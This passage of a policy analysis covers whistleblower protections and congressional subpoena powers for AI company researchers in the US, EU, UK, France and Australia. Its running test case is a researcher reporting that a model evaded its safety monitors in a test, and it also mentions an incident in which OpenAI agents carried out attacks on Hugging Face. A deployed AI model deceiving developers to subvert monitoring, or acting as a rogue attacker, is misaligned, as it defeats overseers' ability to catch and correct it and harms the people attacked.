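SB 53 covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests monitors probably qualifies, but a sales engineer or accountant who comes across the same result does not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. SB 1047, the broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. "Illusion" is a fair description for most company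 staff, but it is too strong for safety researchers, who gained some protections, including a ban on contracts that prevent protected disclosures.

SB 53 lists the state attorney general, "a federal authority" and certain people inside the company as recipients of protected disclosures. Congress is probably a federal authority, though the law does not define the term. The California legislature is not on the list, so the law would not clearly protect a researcher who testified there about a danger that broke no law.

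### New York and Illinois

New York's section 740 is the best existing American law for a person who wants to talk to a legislator. Since its 2022 overhaul, it has protected anyone who reports an employer's practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The report can go to Congress, a state legislature or an elected local body, "or any member or employee thereof", so the law would cover a report made to an aide by phone or in testimony to the New York City Council. No current researcher from an AI company spoke against their company's position before the council in October.

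To be protected, employees must make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to an outside body, unless they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious, that the employer would destroy evidence, or that a supervisor already knows and will not act.

The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds no whistleblower protection of its own, but it gives developers new duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Staff who believe their company has ignored one of these duties can report a breach of law under section 740, which is easier than arguing about how dangerous the model is.

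Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of unlawful conduct, but Illinois is now another exception. Since 2025 its general Whistleblower Act has also protected staff who report a practice that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Staff can also rely on the act when they report a breach of SB 315, the state's frontier AI law. The act's wording fits evidence to a state committee well, but it fits evidence to Congress less clearly, because the act defines public bodies as those of the state and its local governments.

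### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more kinds of people than any of the American laws, including shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and the staff of suppliers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended the directive to people who report violations of the Act. The European Commission opened a channel for confidential reports to its AI Office in November 2025.

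The directive does less for people who speak to legislators. It protects reports made inside the company and to official authorities, but its preamble lists disclosures to "elected officials", along with those to the media and on social media, as examples of making information public. A person who goes public is protected only if an official report has not led to appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or manifest, or that the authorities would retaliate or fail to act effectively. A researcher who telephones a member of the European Parliament before writing to the AI Office may therefore lose protection they would have had by writing to the AI Office first.

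Under the directive, once a person shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm had another cause. People who had reasonable grounds to think a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Britain left the EU before the directive took effect and has its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. Workers may report to "prescribed persons", who are mostly regulators, and in 2014 ministers added members of the House of Commons to the list. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that it concerns a matter for which the list names a regulator. This last condition is awkward for AI because Britain has no general AI regulator. A worker who reports a failed monitor has to connect the failure to the remit of, say, the Health and Safety Executive or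 the Information Commissioner.

UK whistleblowing law covers disclosures about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even a lawful one, but the danger must have happened, be happening or be "likely". Tribunals have read "likely" to mean probable, which is a hard standard to meet for a researcher worried about a small chance of enormous harm. A separate act of 1892 makes it a crime to punish a person for evidence given to a committee of either House of Parliament, although prosecutors hardly ever use it.

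### What the federal bill would change

Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect staff who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, a violation of federal law related to AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

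The bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. It excludes vague or trivial worries, but Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. LawAI considers this standard the bill's most important feature because it would let staff warn of a danger without identifying a law the company had broken. Senator Coons's office (2025) presented the bill as a response to the gap between what companies and regulators know, a gap that legislators also face.

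The bill protects disclosures to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", the same wording as Sarbanes-Oxley. It also protects people who testify in or assist "any investigation of Congress". It doesn't mention congressional aides or state or city legislators. A court would probably treat a conversation with a senator's aide as a disclosure to the senator, but New York's drafters removed any doubt about aides by including the words "or employee".

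Under the bill, dismissed staff would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill uses the rules of proof in an aviation safety law that, like Sarbanes-Oxley, requires the employer to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. No contract, including an agreement to arbitrate, could waive these rights. The bill would not offer whistleblowers rewards like those the SEC pays.

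The bill gives workers six years to sue, which Legal 500 contrasts with the three years that federal employees generally have. But a worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. The aviation law allows 90 days for that complaint, and the bill does not set a different period. A researcher who waited a year, thinking five remained, might be too late to bring a case. The bill's sponsors could add their own filing deadline to it, as Sarbanes-Oxley's drafters did.

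### Gaps that supporters want to close

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They say that it would require the whistleblower to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could point to any response, even a cosmetic one. The problem is real, though they somewhat overstate it. The bill protects a person who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation, so the researcher would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. A company that had quickly repaired its monitors would still have a good argument that no reasonable researcher could think it had failed to respond.

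The bill also does not protect many outside evaluators. It covers paid employees and contractors, but evaluation groups often test models under unpaid partnerships with AI companies. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

Several of their other proposals address pressures that are especially strong at AI companies. Double back pay may mean little to a researcher whose unvested shares are worth more than the salary, so they want the bill to mention equity. They would also ban retaliation through a person's visa. New York already bars employers from retaliating by reporting someone to the immigration authorities or threatening to do so. If the law presumed that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, the employer would have to explain suspicious timing. In cases like the OpenAI dismissals,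 that might matter more than a larger award.

They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, because Congress has passed few AI laws itself. Other proposals would let staff go public when reporting through official channels fails, fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, and forbid companies to discourage reports, as the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements already does for securities violations. Such a fine would deter companies more than paying damages to a single researcher, but it would also give the industry a much stronger reason to fight the bill.

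### Objections to the bill

The bill has attracted plenty of public endorsement and little detailed public opposition, but its text leaves room for serious objections.

The bill's coverage is broad. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes any system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets", and almost any business that pays staff counts as an employer. A supermarket chain that forecasts its sales with machine learning would face the same rules as OpenAI. The bill excludes common products such as word processors, and the subject test would rule out many complaints, but a business could still ask why a law about frontier AI applies to it. A size threshold like the ones in state laws would address this objection, but it would leave out small companies that handle dangerous models.

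A better objection is that the bill could weaken security. Under it, a researcher could report an unrepaired weakness in the protection of model weights to any of the 535 members of Congress without having to use a secure channel. If the report leaked, it would help the thieves the bill is meant to stop. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which excludes the unauthorised disclosure of classified material, but most of what AI companies know is not classified. Congress could meet the objection by asking people to send technical details to a secure office and letting them tell any member the conclusion.

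A company might also object that the strict standard of proof would make it keep staff who leak, since a person who had once written to a senator would be harder to dismiss for an unrelated offence. But aviation employers and listed companies have been subject to this standard for more than 20 years, and it does not stop them from dismissing people whose misconduct they can document.

### Eighteen months without a vote

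The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule the bill himself. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action.

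In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so senators like to attach stalled measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already names them. The Senate does not have to consider an amendment once it is filed. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists other amendments to the same defence bill as "ordered to lie on the table", which means that they wait until a senator calls them up.

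In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote. Any senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in its account of another bill. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. The amendment could still pass if negotiators add its text to the final defence bill. Otherwise both lapse on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Grassley will then be in the minority party, so Democrats such as Coons would have to press for a hearing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bipartisan interest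 in AI safety but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other the White House. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator and has just won a seat in the House, has put AI whistleblower protections on his agenda.

### The White House letter on Utah's HB 286

The opposition on record concerns broader state laws with whistleblower sections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House and a former Google sales manager, proposed HB 286 in 2026. It would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue without waiting for a state official to take up their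 case.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The article credits the White House with helping to stop the bill, and the order of events supports that claim but does not prove it. The quoted words apply to the whole bill, so they are weak evidence that the administration objected to the whistleblower section in particular. A legislator elsewhere could still conclude that whistleblower protections are safer in a separate bill. Fiefia's bill did not hurt him politically, and in June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the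 vote.

Congress may also limit state laws directly through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Under a summary Trahan published in November, however, more protective state laws would stand. Even if the bill left state whistleblower laws alone, it could weaken them indirectly. For example, staff in New York could not report a breach of the RAISE Act's incident rules if those rules no longer applied.

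### The test case in California, New York, London and Paris

Suppose that in each of four places, a legislator's office calls the researcher who ran the failed test, and the researcher answers, "Yes, in one test, and I'm worried about it." In the two American cases, the caller works for a US senator.

In California the researcher almost certainly belongs to the group that SB 53 covers, and a senator is probably a federal authority. The test result itself is harder to bring under the law, because SB 53 counts a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring as a critical safety incident only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The researcher has a stronger case if the company promised in its published safety framework that monitors would catch such behaviour and knows they did not, because the researcher can then report a possible breach of SB 53.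 Sending the same report to the state attorney general would avoid the doubt about whether the senator's office counts as a federal authority.

The New York researcher has the strongest position, because the law protects reports of danger and the aide is an "employee" of Congress. Managers already know the result because the company investigated it, and this probably satisfies the researcher's duty to tell the employer or excuses the researcher from it. As with the government evaluator, one failure in a test may not amount to a substantial and specific danger, so the researcher's answer to the aide should mention any plan to release the model with the same monitors.

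If an aide to a member of the House of Commons calls a researcher in London, the researcher may tell the MP about a danger to health or safety, but has to show that the danger is probable and that a listed regulator deals with it. A safer route is to ask the MP to have a select committee request written evidence. Once the committee accepts the evidence, parliamentary privilege applies, regardless of how likely the harm is or whether it falls within a regulator's remit. A US senator's aide could help the same researcher much less, because American legislators are not on the British list of people who may receive such disclosures.

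The Paris researcher gets a call from the office of a deputy in the National Assembly. French law goes further than the EU directive requires, protecting reports of a "threat or harm to the general interest" as well as breaches. This helps the researcher because the AI Act generally does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, so the failed test may not be a breach of it. But French law does not list deputies among the authorities that can receive these reports. A private answer to the deputy would at best count as public disclosure, which is protected only if there is an imminent or manifest danger or an earlier official report has failed. The researcher can safely report the test to the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman who handles whistleblower cases, and tell the deputy's office which authority to ask.

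## Subpoenas, closed sessions and private interviews

Whistleblower laws protect people who choose to speak, while a subpoena compels testimony, whether from a company that would rather say nothing or from an employee who wants to answer but fears the employer. Committees threaten subpoenas far more often than they enforce them, so whether recipients comply depends largely on what they expect to happen if they refuse.

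### Issuing a subpoena

A congressional subpoena orders someone to testify, hand over documents or both. House rules let a committee authorise one by majority vote or give that power to its chair, and most committees have done the latter. On the House Oversight and Judiciary committees, the chair only has to consult the senior minority member, according to a law firm cited in The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Many Senate committees require the senior minority member's agreement or a vote.

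To issue a valid subpoena, a congressional committee must have authority over the subject, a legislative purpose and questions relevant to that subject. An inquiry into AI safety easily meets these conditions while Congress is considering bills on it. A company normally can't sue to block the subpoena, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the Constitution shields members of Congress from such suits. To contest it, the company has to refuse to comply and then defend itself if the committee pursues the matter.

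There are few valid grounds for refusing a committee's subpoena. A committee does not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason. Individuals can invoke the right against self-incrimination, but companies cannot. Attorney-client privilege is less settled. Committees have long claimed that they decide whether to honour it, while the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that people who receive subpoenas keep it. Meta's lawyers reportedly advised researchers to involve them in sensitive work so that the privilege would apply. An AI company that did this with its safety tests might be able to withhold the results from a committee.

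A document subpoena covers only records that already exist. If nobody at OpenAI has counted how often its models exceeded their limits, a committee can demand the logs, but committee staff will have to count the cases.

### Refusal and contempt

Most subpoenas lead to a negotiation in which the company's lawyers and the committee's staff argue over which years to cover, whose emails to search and which passages the company may black out. The company has an advantage because only it knows which documents it has. If the talks fail, the chair can start contempt proceedings, but other people control most of the later steps.

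| Step | Who decides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The chair, or the committee by vote | A chair who does not want the evidence |
| Negotiation | The chair and the company's lawyers | Delay |
| Contempt vote in committee | A majority of the committee | Members who side with the company |
| Referral for prosecution | The full House or Senate | In the Senate, 41 members can normally block a vote |
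| Prosecution | The Justice Department | The administration may decline |
| Lawsuit to enforce the subpoena | The full House or Senate, then a federal judge | Appeals |
| Detention by Congress itself | The full House or Senate | Neither chamber has done this since the 1930s |

Contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by one month to a year in prison and a fine. By law, the federal prosecutor in Washington has a "duty" to take a referral to a grand jury, but the Justice Department decides for itself whether to prosecute. During the Biden administration, it prosecuted Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, who had defied subpoenas from the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, and both served four months. It declined to prosecute Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, whom the House had also referred.

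After the November elections, *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*, an AFP report in Arab News, described committees that could compel executives to testify "under threat of prosecution". President Trump's Justice Department would have to bring the charges, and some AI executives are close to him. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring a contempt case, so someone who defied a committee in 2027 could be charged under the next president.

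Prosecution punishes a refusal but doesn't produce the documents. The Senate can seek them without the Justice Department, because a 1978 law lets its own lawyers ask a federal judge to enforce a subpoena against a private party. It used this power against Backpage, a classified-advertising website that a subcommittee suspected of helping sex traffickers. The subcommittee issued its subpoena in October 2015, the Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to sue, and a judge ordered the company to comply that August. The subcommittee published its report in January 2017. The documents showed that Backpage had edited adverts to remove words that would have revealed illegal transactions, which a voluntary witness from the company probably wouldn't have told the Senate.

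The case took about 15 months, which is quick for a contested subpoena but slow compared with the pace of AI development. If Senate Democrats tried the same with an AI company in 2027, their 56 members would probably need the votes of at least four Republicans to end debate on the resolution.

### Subpoenas for willing witnesses

Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner both testified to the New York City Council under subpoena. Kokotajlo was hardly reluctant, since he had spoken to a Senate subcommittee five days earlier. Lawyers call a subpoena to a willing witness "friendly". It lets the witness tell a former employer, an arbitrator or a future colleague that the law required the testimony. Non-disclosure agreements also usually make an exception for testimony required by law.

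A friendly subpoena has to cover what the witness knows, because the legal duty extends only to the questions asked and the documents listed. A witness who volunteers other confidential information is not excused for disclosing it. Committee staff therefore need to learn roughly what the witness could say, usually through the witness's lawyer, before they write the subpoena. They also need the chair's cooperation, so a minority member who has found a valuable witness may be unable to offer a subpoena.

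A subpoena does not by itself protect a serving employee's job. A dismissed witness would have to rely on whichever whistleblower law applied.

### Threatening or punishing a witness

Obstructing a congressional inquiry corruptly, or by threats or force, is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A manager who deletes logs to keep them from a committee could also face up to 20 years under the law on tampering with witnesses and evidence. That law can apply even if Congress has not yet opened an inquiry, but prosecutors must show that the manager had a foreseeable proceeding in mind.

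The same tampering law applies to a manager who uses threats, or "corruptly persuades" someone, to prevent or change their testimony to Congress. Telling a researcher "You will lose your job if you answer the committee's questions" could be a serious crime. A company lawyer who advises staff to let the legal department handle committee calls has probably not broken the law, because the Supreme Court held in 2005 that people "corruptly" persuade only if they know they are doing wrong.

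The law protects witnesses much less after the hearing. The federal crime of retaliating against a congressional witness covers bodily injury and damage to physical property but does not mention dismissal. A separate ban on interfering with someone's livelihood protects only people who gave information to law enforcement officers. Threatening a researcher before the hearing may be a crime, but a manager who makes no threat and dismisses the researcher a month afterwards may not have committed one. Prosecutors could argue that the dismissal was meant to scare other witnesses, but they would have to prove that intent.

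The Justice Department also prosecutes witness intimidation. A committee that suspects a company of intimidating a witness can refer the matter to the department, publicise it or call the company's managers to explain themselves.

### The majority's power

On 10 August 2026, the day Greg Casar sent his questions to OpenAI, he and 18 other Democrats urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They had to ask Johnson because minority members cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. She noted that Johnson had met Altman in June and come away pleased. When OpenAI and Anthropic sent answers that Casar thought inadequate, his office announced a new deadline of 15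 September, but he could not penalize the companies for missing it.

House rules let the minority party call its own witnesses for a day once the majority has scheduled a hearing. The minority can also propose a subpoena in committee, which can pass if a few majority members vote for it. In July 2025 several Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee joined Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

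Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. No committee chairmanship is official until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The people who expect to lead committees have made many promises, only some of them about AI safety.

- Robert Garcia, the expected chair of House Oversight, told the president and his family to "lawyer up". He said businesses that had been "in bed with the Trumps" would have "no choice but to respond to our questions", according to Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*.
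- Maggie Hassan, the expected chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, advertised for investigators and an adviser on AI security and safety, as National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* noted.
- Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House science committee, said she would focus on "responsible regulations for AI".

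Hassan's job advertisements are better evidence than the speeches, because a committee that hires an AI specialist is spending money on the subject. Garcia spoke mainly about corruption, and his staff will also be busy with the Epstein files and immigration enforcement.

Democrats have not agreed which committee should take the lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, said in October that he would not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

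The change of majority may affect companies sooner than government agencies. In November the White House counsel, William Scharf, wrote to Garcia that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality", which suggests that the administration will resist. Investigators who meet such resistance may turn to companies, for which refusing is riskier, according to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*. Legislators who want CAISSI's test results could therefore end up asking the companies whose models it tested.

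### SpaceXAI and the New York City Council

A credible threat of a subpoena can get companies to attend a hearing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend the New York council's October hearing after Speaker Julie Menin threatened subpoenas. Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento* also lists Meta, though other accounts say Meta had already agreed. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok chatbot, did not respond to the council's requests, so Menin subpoenaed it. According to CBS News, the company replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing.

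The council then told SpaceXAI that it would ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reports that, according to Menin, the company agreed two days later to testify. The council's threat was more credible than one from a House committee would be, because the council needed only a judge and did not have to persuade a prosecutor. The company testified 11 days after the missed hearing.

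The council gained less from the testimony than from the threat that preceded it. Its subpoena had called for Musk or another representative, and SpaceX sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior director of global government affairs, who testified by video on 16 October. EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reported that she avoided questions about the dismissal of Devin Kim, an early employee. Kim had told the committee that the company considered tasteful nude images acceptable. Menin called Castillo Madrid's testimony "not credible" and said that Grok had produced sexualised images with Menin's own face within seconds.

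Menin has bills to pass and is not a neutral judge of the testimony. But the council had let the company choose its witness, and the result was the same as with several company witnesses on 5 October. Councillors could instead have subpoenaed the head of safety testing by name.

### Senator Hawley's demands to OpenAI

Unlike Casar, Senator Josh Hawley held a chairmanship. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported his letter of 9 September demanding OpenAI's records. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* states that Hawley's letter called it "reckless" that the company had continued testing after it noticed rogue behaviour.

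MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* describes Hawley's complaint about the outside investigation. The investigators could not question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the agents' attack activity. They also did not determine when OpenAI learned what the agents were doing, so Hawley's charge that the company knew and carried on went beyond their findings. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on the same day. His letter (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and limited the data to a single week.

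Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) said OpenAI was unlikely to comply, given how little it had sent Casar. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the public record is consistent with that prediction. Neither OpenAI nor Hawley appears to have published an answer to the 16 questions. OpenAI may have sent documents privately, since committees often keep evidence confidential during an inquiry. Hawley does not appear to have issued a subpoena.

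The hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Its main outcome was a proposal by Hawley, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, for a bill to make companies liable when they design agents recklessly. He could argue for the bill without knowing what else was in OpenAI's files, which may explain why he did not push harder to get them.

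Hawley has sent such demands before. In September 2025 he asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI for communications about their chatbot policies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). He loses the chair in January 2027, and Hassan, whose committee oversees the subcommittee, will largely determine whether anyone pursues his questions to OpenAI.

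### Private ways to give evidence

A witness who fears publicity, or knows something dangerous to publish, can speak to legislators in several ways.

- A closed hearing leaves a transcript, but the committee normally has to vote to close the session, for example to protect national security.
- In a staff interview, committee lawyers may take informal notes or, in a "transcribed interview", make a full record.
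- An anonymous tip line lets someone send information without giving a name. The staff cannot judge the source or ask a follow-up question unless the person leaves a way to reply.
- An off-the-record briefing leaves no transcript, and members undertake not to quote the speaker.

Each successive route on this list requires less of the speaker and gives the committee less that it can use in public. A tip can still be valuable, because staff who know that a particular test took place can demand the report on it. A bill before the New York council would create incentives for insiders to report safety problems.

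House members and staff questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a private transcribed interview on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him at a public hearing two days later. The questions covered a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent and the export of chips to China. He did little to reassure legislators at either session, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

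*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records two Democrats' complaints about the private interview, and both apply equally to AI safety. Gregory Meeks of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that it "should not replace a public hearing". Jim Himes objected that a Republican chairman had kept out the House Intelligence Committee, whose regular briefings had prepared its members to ask how the chips reached China. Whoever controls attendance at a private session can exclude the members who know which questions to ask.

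### The closed AI Insight Forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited technology executives, researchers and advocates to nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a part in regulating AI. Because the session was closed, the public had to rely on his account and could not ask Altman or Musk which regulations they had in mind.

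Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had objected in a letter to Schumer that June. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," they wrote. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, renewed the argument on 30 November, the day before Senate Democrats re-elected him. They make three main claims about the forums:

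- Executives got extraordinary access to senators, and neither the press nor the public could test what they said.
- The Senate released no comprehensive record, and the report that followed emphasised funding and had little on safeguards.
- The secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills, because the public did not understand the proposals or the need to act.

The first claim is the most persuasive. Rotenberg, who has testified to Congress dozens of times, points out that the commission on the September 11 attacks held public hearings on matters of national security. The second claim needs a qualification, because Schumer's office published written statements from many participants, though these do not record how the participants answered sceptical senators.

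The link to the failure of legislation is weaker. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. The Senate also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one in May where Altman testified under oath, and no federal safety law followed those either. Hawley's public hearing this September ended without agreement.

In a closed meeting, legislators can ask basic questions without looking foolish and change their minds without an opponent recording it. Speakers can admit doubts that a newspaper would turn into a headline. Bernie Sanders may have wanted this from his private briefing for senators in September. But two of the invited speakers, Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, regularly give their warnings in public, so privacy was unlikely to make them much franker.

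The case for secrecy depends on what the speaker stands to lose. A researcher who could be dismissed has a good reason to speak in private first, but a chief executive who can't be dismissed for answering a senator has a much weaker one. The executive also gains most from having no transcript, because nobody can later compare the private assurance with what the company did. In 2023 the Senate let some of the least vulnerable people in the industry speak in private.

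Committees can combine private interviews with public hearings. Staff can interview a researcher privately, use the answers to request documents, and then question a senior executive in public about what the documents show. The public record would contain the facts but not the researcher's name.

### Parliamentary privilege in Britain and Australia

Westminster-style parliaments protect witnesses more directly than Congress does. Parliamentary privilege shields select committee witnesses from lawsuits over their evidence. It rests on the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which says that proceedings in Parliament "ought not to be impeached or questioned in any court". The privilege does not cover a witness who repeats the same words to a reporter. A committee can also publish written evidence without the author's name, which puts the information on the public record without publicly identifying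 the witness.

The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution protects members of Congress and their aides but not witnesses. American courts generally protect testimony from defamation suits, though a company could still try to sue a witness for breach of contract.

In November 2018, a British parliamentary committee used its powers to obtain internal Facebook documents after Mark Zuckerberg had refused several invitations to testify on disinformation. Ted Kramer, an American businessman suing Facebook, was in London with the documents, which a California court had sealed. A House of Commons official went to his hotel, and Kramer handed them over after the committee warned him of the consequences of refusing. The committee published about 250 pages under parliamentary privilege. It was lucky that Kramer was in London, because it could not compel Zuckerberg to testify while he was in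 California. Even people in Britain can often refuse with little penalty. In 2019, the Commons found the political strategist Dominic Cummings in contempt for refusing to appear, but only admonished him.

Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 forbids anyone to threaten a witness, or to "inflict any penalty or injury upon, or deprive of any benefit" a person because of evidence given to a committee. The wording plainly covers dismissal and could cover the cancellation of shares, which the American criminal law on witnesses does not mention. Individuals risk up to six months in prison, but the fine would be trivial for a large AI company. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company acted because of the testimony.

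The European Parliament cannot compel company witnesses to appear. In 2024 it withdrew the entry badges of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined to attend sessions on working conditions in its warehouses.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State attorneys general, like legislators, can compel evidence. On 1 October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the cybersecurity risks of its models, including the Hugging Face attack (Grande 2026, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). The state sued the company in November.

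In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses. The state's lawyers can name the researchers they want to question, so OpenAI could not send someone from its policy staff instead. The lawyers also get more time than the few minutes a legislator has, and can show the witness documents.

Legislators may have to wait to see the evidence in the state's case against OpenAI, because judges often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents confidential until trial. A settlement could leave much of that evidence unpublished. OpenAI's lawyers also now have a stronger reason to keep the company's answers to Congress short, since the state could quote them in court.

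### The test case under subpoena

Suppose that in February 2027 a committee subpoenas an AI company for all records of tests in which a model broke a rule and the monitors raised no alarm. The company's lawyers offer records on released models only, and the chair rejects the offer. The lawyers then withhold the main report, claiming attorney-client privilege because a lawyer commissioned it. The committee asks for a list of everything withheld, with dates and authors, which shows that the report exists and who wrote it. The privilege might protect the report, but it does not protect the underlying facts, so the committee can still demand the test logs.

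The chair can also subpoena the researcher by name, which creates a legal duty to appear. A manager who threatened dismissal to prevent the researcher from appearing would risk prosecution. The company will probably offer a lawyer for the hearing, but that lawyer may be representing the company, so the researcher needs a separate one. Suppose the researcher, when asked, testifies that a model evaded its monitors in one test, and the company dismisses the researcher two months later, citing another reason. The subpoena will be evidence that the testimony was compulsory, but not of why the company acted.

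The former colleague and the outside evaluator gain the most from a subpoena, because neither works for the company and each is bound mainly by a contract. The CAISI evaluator gains the least, because a subpoena is hard to enforce against an official whom the White House has ordered not to answer. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute the official for obeying, and the law that the Senate used against Backpage does not cover officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

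### The test case in private

Without a subpoena, the researcher might agree to a confidential staff interview. The staff would learn the date of the test, which monitors failed and where the company keeps the report. They could then ask the company for that report, but if only six people knew about the test, the request would point to the researcher. A safer request would cover every monitoring test over two years, including the one the researcher described, though this would give the staff more to read and make it easier for the company to delay.

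An anonymous tip would protect the researcher better, as long as it did not come from a work computer. But a tip like "A model evaded its monitors last spring" might come from a crank or a competitor, and a chair may not want to risk a public fight over it. A copy of the report would be more convincing, but the company might be able to trace it, and the researcher could face a claim for taking company documents.

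A researcher might tell senators about a failure in a monitoring test at an off-the-record briefing, after they promise not to quote what they hear. If the company's head of policy testifies in public weeks later that he is not aware of any such failure, the senators can't use the briefing to contradict him. They can still ask whether he has read the results of every monitoring test, and who has.

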